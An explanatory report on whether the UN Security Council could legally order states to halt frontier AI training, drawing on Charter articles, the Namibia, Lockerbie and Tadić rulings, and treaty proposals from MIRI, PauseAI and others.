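# UN Security Council decisions as a way to bind states to an AI training halt

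## How the Security Council binds states

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and the main responsibility for international peace and security. Unlike most international bodies, it can give states orders. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but all 193 UN members agreed when they joined the UN to carry out the Council's decisions, including future ones. The Council has used this power to cut off trade with particular countries, order ceasefires and tell governments to stop work on weapons. Whether it could also use it to stop work on advanced AI depends first on how the power works.

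Developers produce an AI model by training it, which means running a very large computation over data, often for weeks or months. A *training halt* is an order or agreement to stop training models above a stated level of computing power or capability. Work on smaller models and use of existing models could continue. A *capability trigger* is a level of AI capability, agreed in advance, that sets off the halt when a model reaches it. States might agree, for instance, that training stops once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon or design its own successor without human help. The trigger determines when the halt begins, but the obligation to stop has to come from some other source of law.

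### From a threat to an order

The Security Council gets its authority from the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945. In Article 24, UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for keeping the peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must in turn respect the purposes and principles in the Charter's opening chapter. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. This determination (a *threat finding*, for short) allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the judgment is largely the Council's own.

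Under Article 40 the Council may, before it settles on a response, call upon the parties to comply with "provisional measures" that keep a situation from getting worse. A ceasefire is the usual example. The Council has used the article to issue binding orders, even though "call upon" sounds like a request. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of the book *The UN Security Council and International Law*, traces these orders back to 1948, when the Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine. In 2006 the Council cited the same article in making it mandatory for Iran to suspend nuclear work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had already required.

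The chapter also stresses that measures under Article 40 are temporary. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described them as a "holding operation". An emergency pause in training while governments examine what a new model can do would be much like that. A halt lasting years would fit more naturally under Article 41, which covers measures without armed force and sets no time limit. The article lists breaks in trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations, but lawyers read the list as open-ended because the words "may include" introduce it.

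Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that measures under Article 41, such as sanctions, "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" mean that the Council need not try sanctions first. In practice, the Council authorises states to use force on its behalf. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report, gives the example of April 1966, when the Council permitted limited force to keep oil from reaching Southern Rhodesia's white-minority government through Mozambique.

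UN members' duty to obey the Security Council comes from Article 25 of the Charter, in which they "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members must act or only some of them, so an order to halt training could in principle go only to the states with large data centres. Article 49 requires members to help one another carry out the Council's measures. Under Article 103, a member's Charter duties prevail over any conflicting duties under other international agreements.

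A government might object that AI training by a private firm inside its borders is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) gives that objection some support, since it bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for "enforcement measures under Chapter VII". An order under Article 41, following a finding of a threat to the peace, would fall within the exception. Provisional measures under Article 40 are less certain, because it isn't obvious that they count as enforcement. If the Council relied on Article 25 alone, the government could argue that the exception didn't apply because the Council hadn't acted under Chapter VII. The government might well lose anyway, since a danger to every other country is hard to describe as essentially domestic.

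### Telling an order from a recommendation

Most Security Council resolutions mix paragraphs that bind states with paragraphs that only recommend, so a reader has to check each one. The WTO guide *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* is too broad when it describes Council resolutions as binding on all UN members.

The leading authority on how the Security Council binds states is *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually known as the Namibia opinion. It is an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. South Africa had kept governing what is now Namibia after the UN General Assembly ended its mandate to do so. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence there illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings that implied it was legal. The resolution did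 not cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

The Court found no support in the Charter for the objection that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 refers to "the decisions of the Security Council" without qualification, and it comes immediately after Article 24, among the Council's general powers. Limiting it to enforcement measures would also make Article 25 redundant, because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding. The Court found the legal basis for the Council's action in Article 24, which it read as giving the Council general powers beyond those in the specific chapters.

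The other objection was that the resolutions were worded more as appeals than as orders. The Court held that whether the Council has used its power to bind must be decided case by case, based on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help to show the legal consequences. The judges noted that in an earlier resolution on Namibia the Council had expressly recalled members' obligations under Article 25. They concluded that the key paragraphs of Resolution 276 were binding, even though one of them began with "calls upon". Every UN member had to comply, including states outside the Council and any Council members that had voted against it.

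The opinion was advisory, and it did not settle the disagreement over Article 25. Security Council Report's study found that members continued to disagree about the article in the Council's sub-committee on Namibia. The disagreement resurfaced in April 2004, during a debate on the draft of Resolution 1540, which concerned keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Brazil's representative thought the text did not need to refer to Chapter VII, since Article 25 already covered all the Council's decisions. The British representative replied, in effect, that the reference underlined that the text was binding.

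Drafters have mostly responded by leaving less to interpretation. Security Council Report says it has become the practice to include three things in a resolution meant to bind: a threat finding, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" at the start of each paragraph that creates a duty. The Council first used the Chapter VII phrase in 1968, in a resolution on Southern Rhodesia, and it later became common. According to Security Council Report's *October 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013), 10 of 37 resolutions in 1990 were under Chapter VII, and 32 of 53 in 2012 made some reference to it.

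Even when the Council acts under Chapter VII, its wording may not bind states. In 2007 it invoked Chapter VII when it urged the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate with a group of experts, but "urges" creates no duty. In 2008 it tightened sanctions on Iran in some paragraphs of a resolution and only called on states to inspect Iranian cargo in others. It is harder to tell whether "demands" creates a duty. Council members treated the August 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait as binding. In Resolution 2817 of March 2026, listed in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, the Council determined that Iranian strikes on Gulf states and Jordan were a serious threat to international peace and security, and demanded that Iran stop them immediately. That determination makes the demand easier to read as an order than it would be alone.

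A resolution that "called upon" states to suspend training could therefore be binding under the Namibia test. But a government that wanted to continue could reasonably argue that the resolution was only advice, and it might be years before a court ruled on the question, if one ever did.

### When an order meets a treaty

The Lockerbie cases show both why the verb in a resolution matters and what effect Article 103 has. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. British and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, and in November 1991 the two governments demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya refused, relying on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aircraft. The treaty gives a state that finds a suspect on its territory a choice between prosecuting and extraditing (Bekker, *International Court of Justice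 Upholds its Jurisdiction in Lockerbie Cases*, 1998). Libya said that it was investigating the men itself and that its own law prohibited their extradition.

In January 1992, in Resolution 731, the Council *urged* Libya to respond fully to the requests. On 3 March Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States at the International Court of Justice and asked for an emergency order to stop them from coercing it. The hearings closed on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748. It found that Libya's failure to respond was a threat to international peace and security, invoked Chapter VII and *decided* that Libya must now comply, which made requests that had hardly changed since January legally binding. The resolution also required all states to apply sanctions from 15 April.

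In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the International Court of Justice voted eleven to five on 14 April to deny Libya an emergency order. Article 25 of the UN Charter required both countries in the case to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Court found on a first look that this duty extended to Resolution 748, adopted on 31 March. Under Article 103, the duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention, so the Court would not use an emergency order to protect whatever rights Libya had held under that treaty before the resolution.

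Four judges in the majority thought Libya had been free to refuse extradition until the Council acted, according to their joint declaration in the International Court of Justice's press summary of the parallel order in the case against the United States. Judge Bedjaoui, dissenting, wrote that the resolution had "annihilated" Libya's rights, though he too presumed it valid at that stage.

The orders were provisional, and the Court did not rule on Libya's complaint that the Council had found a threat to the peace as a pretext for getting round the treaty. Six years later, in a judgment on whether the case could proceed, the International Court of Justice (1998) described Resolution 731 as "a mere recommendation without binding effect". It also held that Resolution 748 could not block the case, because the Council had adopted it after Libya filed. The Court left the full legal effect of Resolution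 748 for a later stage, but the parties dropped the proceedings in 2003. The best judicial authority for Article 103 overriding a treaty in this way is therefore a preliminary ruling, though it is still strong authority because the article's wording is plain.

A training halt would more likely conflict with trade and investment agreements. A state that ordered a foreign-owned data centre to stop work might face a claim under an investment treaty, but it could answer that its Charter obligations prevail under Article 103. Article 103 mentions only international agreements, not private contracts, so in Resolution 748 the Council called on states to apply the sanctions regardless of any earlier contract, licence or permit. A resolution on AI would need a similar clause, because developers and data centre owners sign contracts with each other years ahead.

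### The vote

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A negative vote by any of the five, called a *veto*, defeats the draft even if the other fourteen members support it. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records eight vetoes in 2024 and four in 2025.

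Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes. South Africa argued this in the Namibia proceedings, because two permanent members had abstained when the Council voted to ask for the opinion. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument because the Council's members, including the permanent five, had for many years consistently treated voluntary abstentions as no bar to adopting a resolution. A permanent member that dislikes a training halt but doesn't want to be blamed for stopping it can therefore abstain and let it pass, though the decision will then bind it like any other state.

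Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one provision on regional arrangements. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto a training halt that would apply to its own companies.

The size of the majority does not affect whether a Security Council resolution binds states. On 22 July 2025 all fifteen Council members voted for *Security Council resolution 2788* (2025), on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The resolution urged states to make effective use of negotiation, mediation and similar methods, as UN News reported in *Security Council, in unanimous vote, presses nations to resolve disputes peacefully* (2025), but it did not order them to do so. A resolution with binding wording would have had more legal force even if it had passed by nine votes with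 six abstentions.

The General Assembly, where each member has one vote, can discuss almost any question within the Charter, but Articles 10, 11 and 14 only let it make recommendations to states. It takes binding decisions on some of the UN's internal business, such as the budget. Even if every member voted for it, an Assembly resolution for a training halt would not by itself oblige any of them to stop. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer a question of peace and security to the Council if it requires action. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a situation the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. The UN Secretary-General told the Council that no other UN body can adopt decisions that bind all member states, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Security Council holds power to enforce binding decisions*.

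### How an order reaches a company

In Article 25, UN member states agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but the organisations that train the most advanced models are mostly companies. Security Council Report concluded in 2008 that the Council's decisions bind member states and the UN itself. The Council sometimes also addresses individuals and armed groups, and often seems to intend to bind them, but whether its decisions legally do so was still unsettled then. It would therefore be unwise for a training halt to depend on a Council resolution applying directly to a firm in California or Hangzhou.

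The dependable way for the Council to reach AI companies is through national law. The Council would decide that states shall prevent training above some level, each government would turn that into a statute, regulation or licence condition, and companies would answer to their own authorities. Resolution 1540, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), follows this pattern. In it, the Council decided that all states shall adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It left the details to each state's own procedures and, as the WTO guide notes, each country may draw up its own list of controlled goods. That much freedom would be awkward for AI because, unless the resolution itself set the threshold, two governments could both claim to have stopped dangerous training while setting the limit at very different amounts of computing power.

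The indirect route also leaves a gap between the Council's decision and its enforcement against companies. If a government has no legal power to stop a training run on the day the Council decides, the state may be in breach of the Charter while the company continues training without breaking any law. A company with its headquarters in one country can also rent computing power in another, so the government with authority over the machines may not have authority over the company. Article 48 allows the Council to address only a few states, but if a halt covered only those with leading laboratories, developers could move their next training run somewhere the order didn't apply.

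## Three views on using the Council to halt AI training

People who want governments to be able to halt frontier AI training disagree about what role the Security Council should have. On the *direct-order view*, the Council itself should impose the halt on every UN member. On the *endorsement view*, the United States, China and perhaps a few other AI powers should first agree on a halt, and the Council should then bind all other states to it. On the *other-forum view*, a halt should rest on a treaty, a coalition or national law, and the Council should have a minor role or none.

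Most of the detailed proposals for a halt take the other-forum view. Nobody seems to have argued the direct-order view in full for AI, even though it would make the most use of the Council's powers, so anyone assessing it has to build the case from more general arguments.

### The case for a direct order

Some international lawyers, including Paul Szasz and Eric Rosand, come closest to advocating the direct-order view. They defended the Council making general rules for all states, as well as orders about one country or crisis. They weren't writing about AI. Applied to AI, their argument is mostly that the Council can act quickly and bind every state.

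Treaties take a long time to negotiate, sign and, usually, get through national legislatures, and a state that dislikes the result can stay out. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and an agreed statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker doubts that states will have that long with AI. The Council can act much faster when its members want to. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw. A binding decision covers every UN member at once without ratification, even where it conflicts with a treaty.

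A halt that leaves some countries out may only move the dangerous training there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how soon other developers would catch up after a partial halt. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues were arguing for a treaty, but their estimates also support the direct-order view, because only the Council can legally bind that next developer's government without its consent.

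A Council order would also be harder to leave than a treaty. Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, and the MIRI draft would allow it after twelve months' notice. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the UN Charter has no termination clause. A government that regretted a Council-ordered halt would have to persuade the Council to lift it, or else break the law.

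The speed advantage is smaller than it looks. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) could carry out 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft allows for a training run, in under three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days at the same rate. A Council that met within days of an alarm might stop the larger run but would be far too late for the smaller one. To be of much use, the order would have to be in force beforehand, with some way to start the halt when a model reached the capability trigger.

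A resolution would also need detailed rules. MIRI's report runs to more than fifty pages with its appendices, and much of it deals with what counts as training, where the chips are and who may inspect them. The Council has no staff who could settle these questions, so it would have to rely on outside experts. UN members also disagree about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

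### The case for agreement first

The endorsement view holds that the United States and China should agree on a halt before taking it to the Council. Both have a veto, so a halt that either government opposes will fail there, however strong the legal case for it. Most frontier developers also work in one of the two countries. On this view, the two governments should first settle thresholds, inspections and the protection of secrets between themselves. They should then use the Council to extend the agreement to states that took no part in it, which the Council does well, as it did in 2013 with an American-Russian plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons.

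Time is again the main reason to use the Council rather than simply invite the other states to join. Finke considers an agreement signed by China and the NATO countries, with some capable states still outside it. To work out how much notice a party should give before withdrawing, Finke uses a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. Getting every state to ratify a treaty could easily take years, so an outsider might build and use such a centre while its neighbours were still debating whether to sign. A Council resolution would legally bind outsiders on the day it passed, though it would not necessarily stop them in practice.

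The other reason is that small agreements have a legitimacy problem. Baker thinks a deal among a few leading states would be much easier to reach than a global one, and that the pace of AI is a good reason to favour it. But harm from AI won't stay within those states' borders, and people elsewhere would have had no say in the deal. Baker proposes committing to a global regime from the start and opening the deal to all states. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1990, when they pledged in their chemical weapons accord to work towards a worldwide ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

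Council endorsement would only partly help with legitimacy. Even if all five permanent members voted in favour, they would need four of the ten elected members to reach nine votes, so the great powers would have to win over some countries without large AI industries. Most states would still be obeying a rule they did not help write. If the Council endorsed the deal word for word, even the elected members would have had little influence on it.

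The closest proposal for AI concerns military uses. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, thought a comprehensive binding treaty unlikely and expected any new multilateral agreement to take time. The paper suggested that in the meantime the main users of military AI could declare, alone or jointly, that humans would keep responsibility for decisions, and that a Security Council resolution could endorse those declarations. The sequence is the same as in the endorsement view, but the Council's task would be much easier because states would be making promises about their own conduct and the Council would mostly be adding authority to them. Endorsing a training halt would mean imposing duties on states that had made no such promises.

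Writers on AI agreements more often think of the Council as an enforcer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes as its model the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA reports a violation and the Council may respond with sanctions or other measures. Finke finds the same expectation in the literature on AI limits, where a breach might lead to sanctions or come before the Council. This role requires less of the Council than endorsement does, because the treaty creates the duty and the Council deals with parties that break it. A state that never joined the treaty has not broken it, so the Council would need a separate reason to act against that state.

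### A treaty with its own council

The MIRI draft treaty is the most complete proposal for halting AI training without a Security Council order. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades.

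The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The draft bans any run above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, since many are already public and nobody can recall them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that limit by accident.

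The ban would immediately prohibit training runs on the scale of existing ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, partly because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. They would also restrict research into more efficient training for the same reason. Each party would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

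Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use computation as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also think it is a mistake to wait for a dangerous capability to appear, because governments would then have to control the running of the finished model as well as the training of new ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their design, makes the same argument, noting that officials might have to monitor even small clusters and that containing the model could be prohibitively difficult. This is a serious objection to any halt that begins with a capability trigger, whether the Council or a treaty imposes it. The objection is weaker if the trigger is well below the level that governments fear, so that the halt begins while existing models are still manageable. The draft keeps something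 like a capability trigger for permitted runs, since its technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring finds worrying capabilities.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts only when both countries agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that these two countries matter most for AI and that a small body can amend the agreement quickly. In effect, the arrangement keeps the American and Chinese vetoes from the Security Council and drops the British, French and Russian ones.

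A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits on computation but has an Executive Council of fifteen. Five seats go to the Security Council's permanent members, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. This nearly matches the Security Council's membership, but no member has a veto. Most decisions, including the approval of short-notice inspections, need a simple majority. This addresses the complaint about legitimacy better than a council of two does, but it's hard to see Washington or Beijing accepting it when the other members could outvote them on whether inspectors enter their data centres.

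### States outside the treaty

Since a treaty binds only its parties, the MIRI draft requires each party to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from working towards superintelligence. Parties would also deny outsiders AI chips and chipmaking equipment that could help them develop it. States that join could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refuse could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every country and could suppress dangerous development in the rest.

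If all this fails, the draft allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against another party or an outsider. These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. The party must have credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Other parties agree not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, because it gives frightened governments other options to try first.

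The treaty's article on Protective Actions lists an "Appeal to the UN Security Council for action" alongside trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as examples of steps that should come before force. A party can skip these steps in an emergency. In their commentary on disputes, Scher and colleagues add that the Executive Council's recommendations may also go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council would thus help enforce a duty to halt that comes from the treaty.

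The legal basis for Protective Actions is the draft's weakest part. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, along with the Security Council's sanctions on Iran and North Korea. But under Chapter VII the Security Council decides whether to act, while the draft lets a single state decide, with review by the Executive Council. They justify action by one state as self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is difficult to describe as an armed attack. A state that signed the draft would at least have accepted the risk of a strike, but one that never signed could reasonably call a strike illegal. A Chapter VII resolution could supply the missing authority, so supporters of the MIRI draft have a reason to want more from the Security Council than the appeal they list.

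Taiwan is a problem for all three views. It makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member, so members' duty under Article 25 does not apply to it in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

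### Other treaty proposals

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants all UN member states to sign a treaty agreed at a summit of national leaders. Large training runs and new model releases would need approval from an agency modelled on the IAEA. Systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be allowed only if their safety was guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or was expected to be more capable. PauseAI's limit on operations is ten times MIRI's, but its requirement that every UN member sign is far stricter, and one government could hold up the whole treaty by refusing.

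In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a convention that starts with broad principles and adds binding rules later through separate protocols. Under the protocol on public safety, AI systems that pose negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. More dangerous systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until better safety measures were available. A core group could adopt the protocol first, as long as it eventually applied to everyone.

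Cass-Beggs and colleagues would divide the decision about when a system is too dangerous between two bodies. A scientific commission would assess the risk, and a political council would decide how much risk the world would tolerate and make enforcement decisions. When scientists disagreed, the council would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. Cass-Beggs and colleagues conceded that methods for assessing such risks were still at an early stage, so in practice the cautious estimate might decide most of the hard cases.

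Law professors Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), argue for a narrower approach, a binding convention only on the conditions under which developers may build frontier models and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas). They think states are more likely to accept this because it would not regulate the rest of the AI industry. Like Baker, they would accept starting with the leading AI states, and they cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Partial Test Ban Treaty as agreements that started small.

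### National law alone

Some people would skip the international stage, at least at first. Only a government with authority over a data centre can make its operator switch off a training run, and it can do so without asking other states. PauseAI argues that individual countries can and should pause now, above all the United States, where almost all the leading companies were based when it wrote. Distrust of international bodies is another reason to prefer national action. At a Council meeting in September 2025, the main US delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Kratsios was not calling for a national halt, but a government with that view could be expected to stop training only under its own laws.

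National law can also affect other countries. MIRI explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. A few governments could therefore slow training almost everywhere by refusing export licences. Baker thinks existing American export controls could become the basis for a wider system among allies.

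Such a halt would be hard to sustain. PauseAI itself doesn't expect a country to give up its competitive position for long if others carry on, and Finke put the American lead over China at about seven months in mid-2026. That could be enough for an emergency pause while officials examine an alarming model, but it clearly isn't enough for a halt of several years. Export controls would provide more time, but smuggling weakens them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

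### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about law. To order a halt directly, the Council would have to treat a model that may not yet have harmed anyone as a threat to the peace, and place a lasting duty on all states because of it. Endorsement needs much the same power, although states are less likely to challenge a resolution that both AI superpowers support. The Council's debates may make a threat finding easier. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council is already helping to shape norms on AI and conflict by treating AI as a matter of international peace and security. Treaties and national laws don't need a threat finding unless someone wants the Council to authorise force.

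A *trigger finding* is a formal statement by a named body that a model has reached a capability trigger. Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the scientific assessment from the political decision, while the MIRI draft lets a technical body act first and gives the United States and China a veto afterwards. Supporters of the direct-order view have to explain whether the Council could commit itself in advance to another body's finding. If the Council couldn't, it would have to vote in the middle of the crisis, and a direct order would lose most of its promised speed.

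A vote in a crisis would also give each permanent member a chance to protect its own companies. Supporters of endorsement hope to avoid a veto by bringing a text to the Council only once the main powers have accepted it. The MIRI draft still lets either of its two founding members block a decision, but it removes the risk that an unrelated dispute, such as a war in Europe, leads Russia, Britain or France to block a halt that Washington and Beijing both want.

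None of the three views includes a good way to make a great power comply. Finke expects concern for reputation to be the main constraint on the great powers unless states build hardware that lets them switch off each other's chips. A Council decision would add little pressure on a permanent member, which could veto any sanctions against itself. It could matter much more for a middle-sized country with a large data centre and no veto.

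The Council's usefulness depends heavily on the countries outside a US-Chinese deal. If the two governments can't agree, either can veto a halt. If they do agree, and control over chips is enough to make other states comply, a resolution may be redundant. The Council has most to offer if they agree but other states can still get the chips, because it could then oblige those states to stop and authorise sanctions or force if they refused. How likely the Council is to make a difference depends on how many chips are already beyond the two governments' control, and on whether the holdouts would obey the Council more readily than they would obey Washington and Beijing.

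## Does the Charter let the Council order a halt?

To order a halt to AI training, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace and impose a lasting duty on every state. Both would be unusual. Most findings of a threat concern a war or crisis in a particular place, and most orders go to the governments or armed groups involved. The argument that the Council could order a halt directly depends on a few exceptions and on whether AI resembles them.

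### How much freedom the Council has

The best-known judicial discussion of the Council's discretion comes from a war crimes case. In May 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. He said that doing so required a treaty or an amendment to the UN Charter, and that no emergency justified acting without one. The trial judges thought it was not their place to question the body that had created the Tribunal. The appeal judges disagreed in the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), usually called the Tadić decision. They held that a court may always check its own jurisdiction, so they could ask whether the Council had acted lawfully.

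In the 1995 Tadić appeal, the judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that the Security Council had the power to create the tribunal. They said the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, and that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, which is easier to define in law. But the Council was created by a treaty and is bound by law, so when it finds a threat to the peace, that finding must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The judges accepted that wide discretion leaves courts little to review, but they thought a court could still object to a decision that plainly contradicted those purposes and principles.

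The appeal judges didn't say where the limits lie, because they didn't need to. War had broken out in the former Yugoslavia long before the Council created the Tribunal, and Tadić had stopped contesting the threat finding by the time of the appeal. The decision therefore offers little guidance on a threat based on something that might happen. Other judges have deferred more to the Council. *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás* (Talmon, 2005), the Hungarian translation of an article on the Council as a lawmaker, cites a 1997 ruling in which the UN tribunal for Rwanda treated the Council's threat findings as beyond judicial review.

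The Tadić decision is more useful to supporters of a halt on the choice of measures. The appeal judges read Article 41 as a "negative definition", under which a measure qualifies as long as it doesn't involve armed force. They also left it to the Council to judge whether a measure would help. Tadić had complained that the Tribunal had done nothing to bring peace, and the complaint failed. A government that challenged a training halt on the grounds that it wouldn't work would probably fail too.

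### What has counted as a threat

The Council's idea of a threat has widened since the Cold War. At a summit of heads of state and government in January 1992, its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a threat to peace and security. The same statement named the spread of weapons of mass destruction. During the rest of the decade, the Council set up tribunals, drew borders and ran territories, but Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that all of this work grew out of specific conflicts.

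The break came seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Council adopted Resolution 1373 and treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. Costa Rica's representative told the General Assembly that the Council had never before declared a phenomenon to be a threat in all circumstances. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council did the same for the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is the closest precedent for AI because the Council was acting on a danger that lay mostly ahead. No terrorist group had ever used a nuclear weapon, and the preamble refers to non-state actors that "may acquire" weapons of these three kinds.

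The Council's response to Ebola is a weaker precedent. In September 2014, when the disease had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, the Council determined in Resolution 2177 that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. It said the disease was undermining stability in the affected countries, two of which had come out of civil war about a decade earlier, and could lead to unrest. The finding shows that a threat needn't involve weapons or a hostile government. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it mostly urged rather than ordered states to take steps such as lifting travel restrictions.

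The Council was more careful with other diseases. In 2000 it said only that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". In 2020 it described COVID-19 as "likely to endanger" international peace, a phrase from Chapter VI, under which the Council makes recommendations. *From State Security to Human Security*, an article on how the Council's jurisdiction has changed, supports the wider view of threats because it allows an earlier response, but acknowledges that the Council's politics may still hold it back.

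Politics has limited the Council most clearly on climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have brought climate-related security risks into the Council's work on preventing conflict. It imposed no emissions cuts, and more than 110 states co-sponsored it. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected to treating climate change as a general security question, and India argued that it belonged in the UN climate negotiations. The defeat doesn't prove that the Council lacked the power to adopt the resolution, and most members evidently thought it had that power, but the draft asked far less of states than a training halt would.

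### A danger that lies ahead

The Charter sets no minimum probability for a threat, and it would be odd if the Council had to wait for an attack before finding a threat of one. Article 1 charges the UN with preventing threats to the peace as well as removing them, so Talmon concludes that the Council can deal with abstract dangers before they become concrete.

Talmon requires a reasonable connection between the danger and the use of force, which is closer for some AI dangers than others. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is an easy case, since the Council already treats the spread of such weapons as a threat. A model that could disable another country's power grid is nearly as easy. The connection is looser if the fear is that developers will lose control of a model, because no state or armed group would have to plan any violence, though the result could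 be extremely violent. Mass unemployment caused by AI would be too remote unless it had brought some country close to war.

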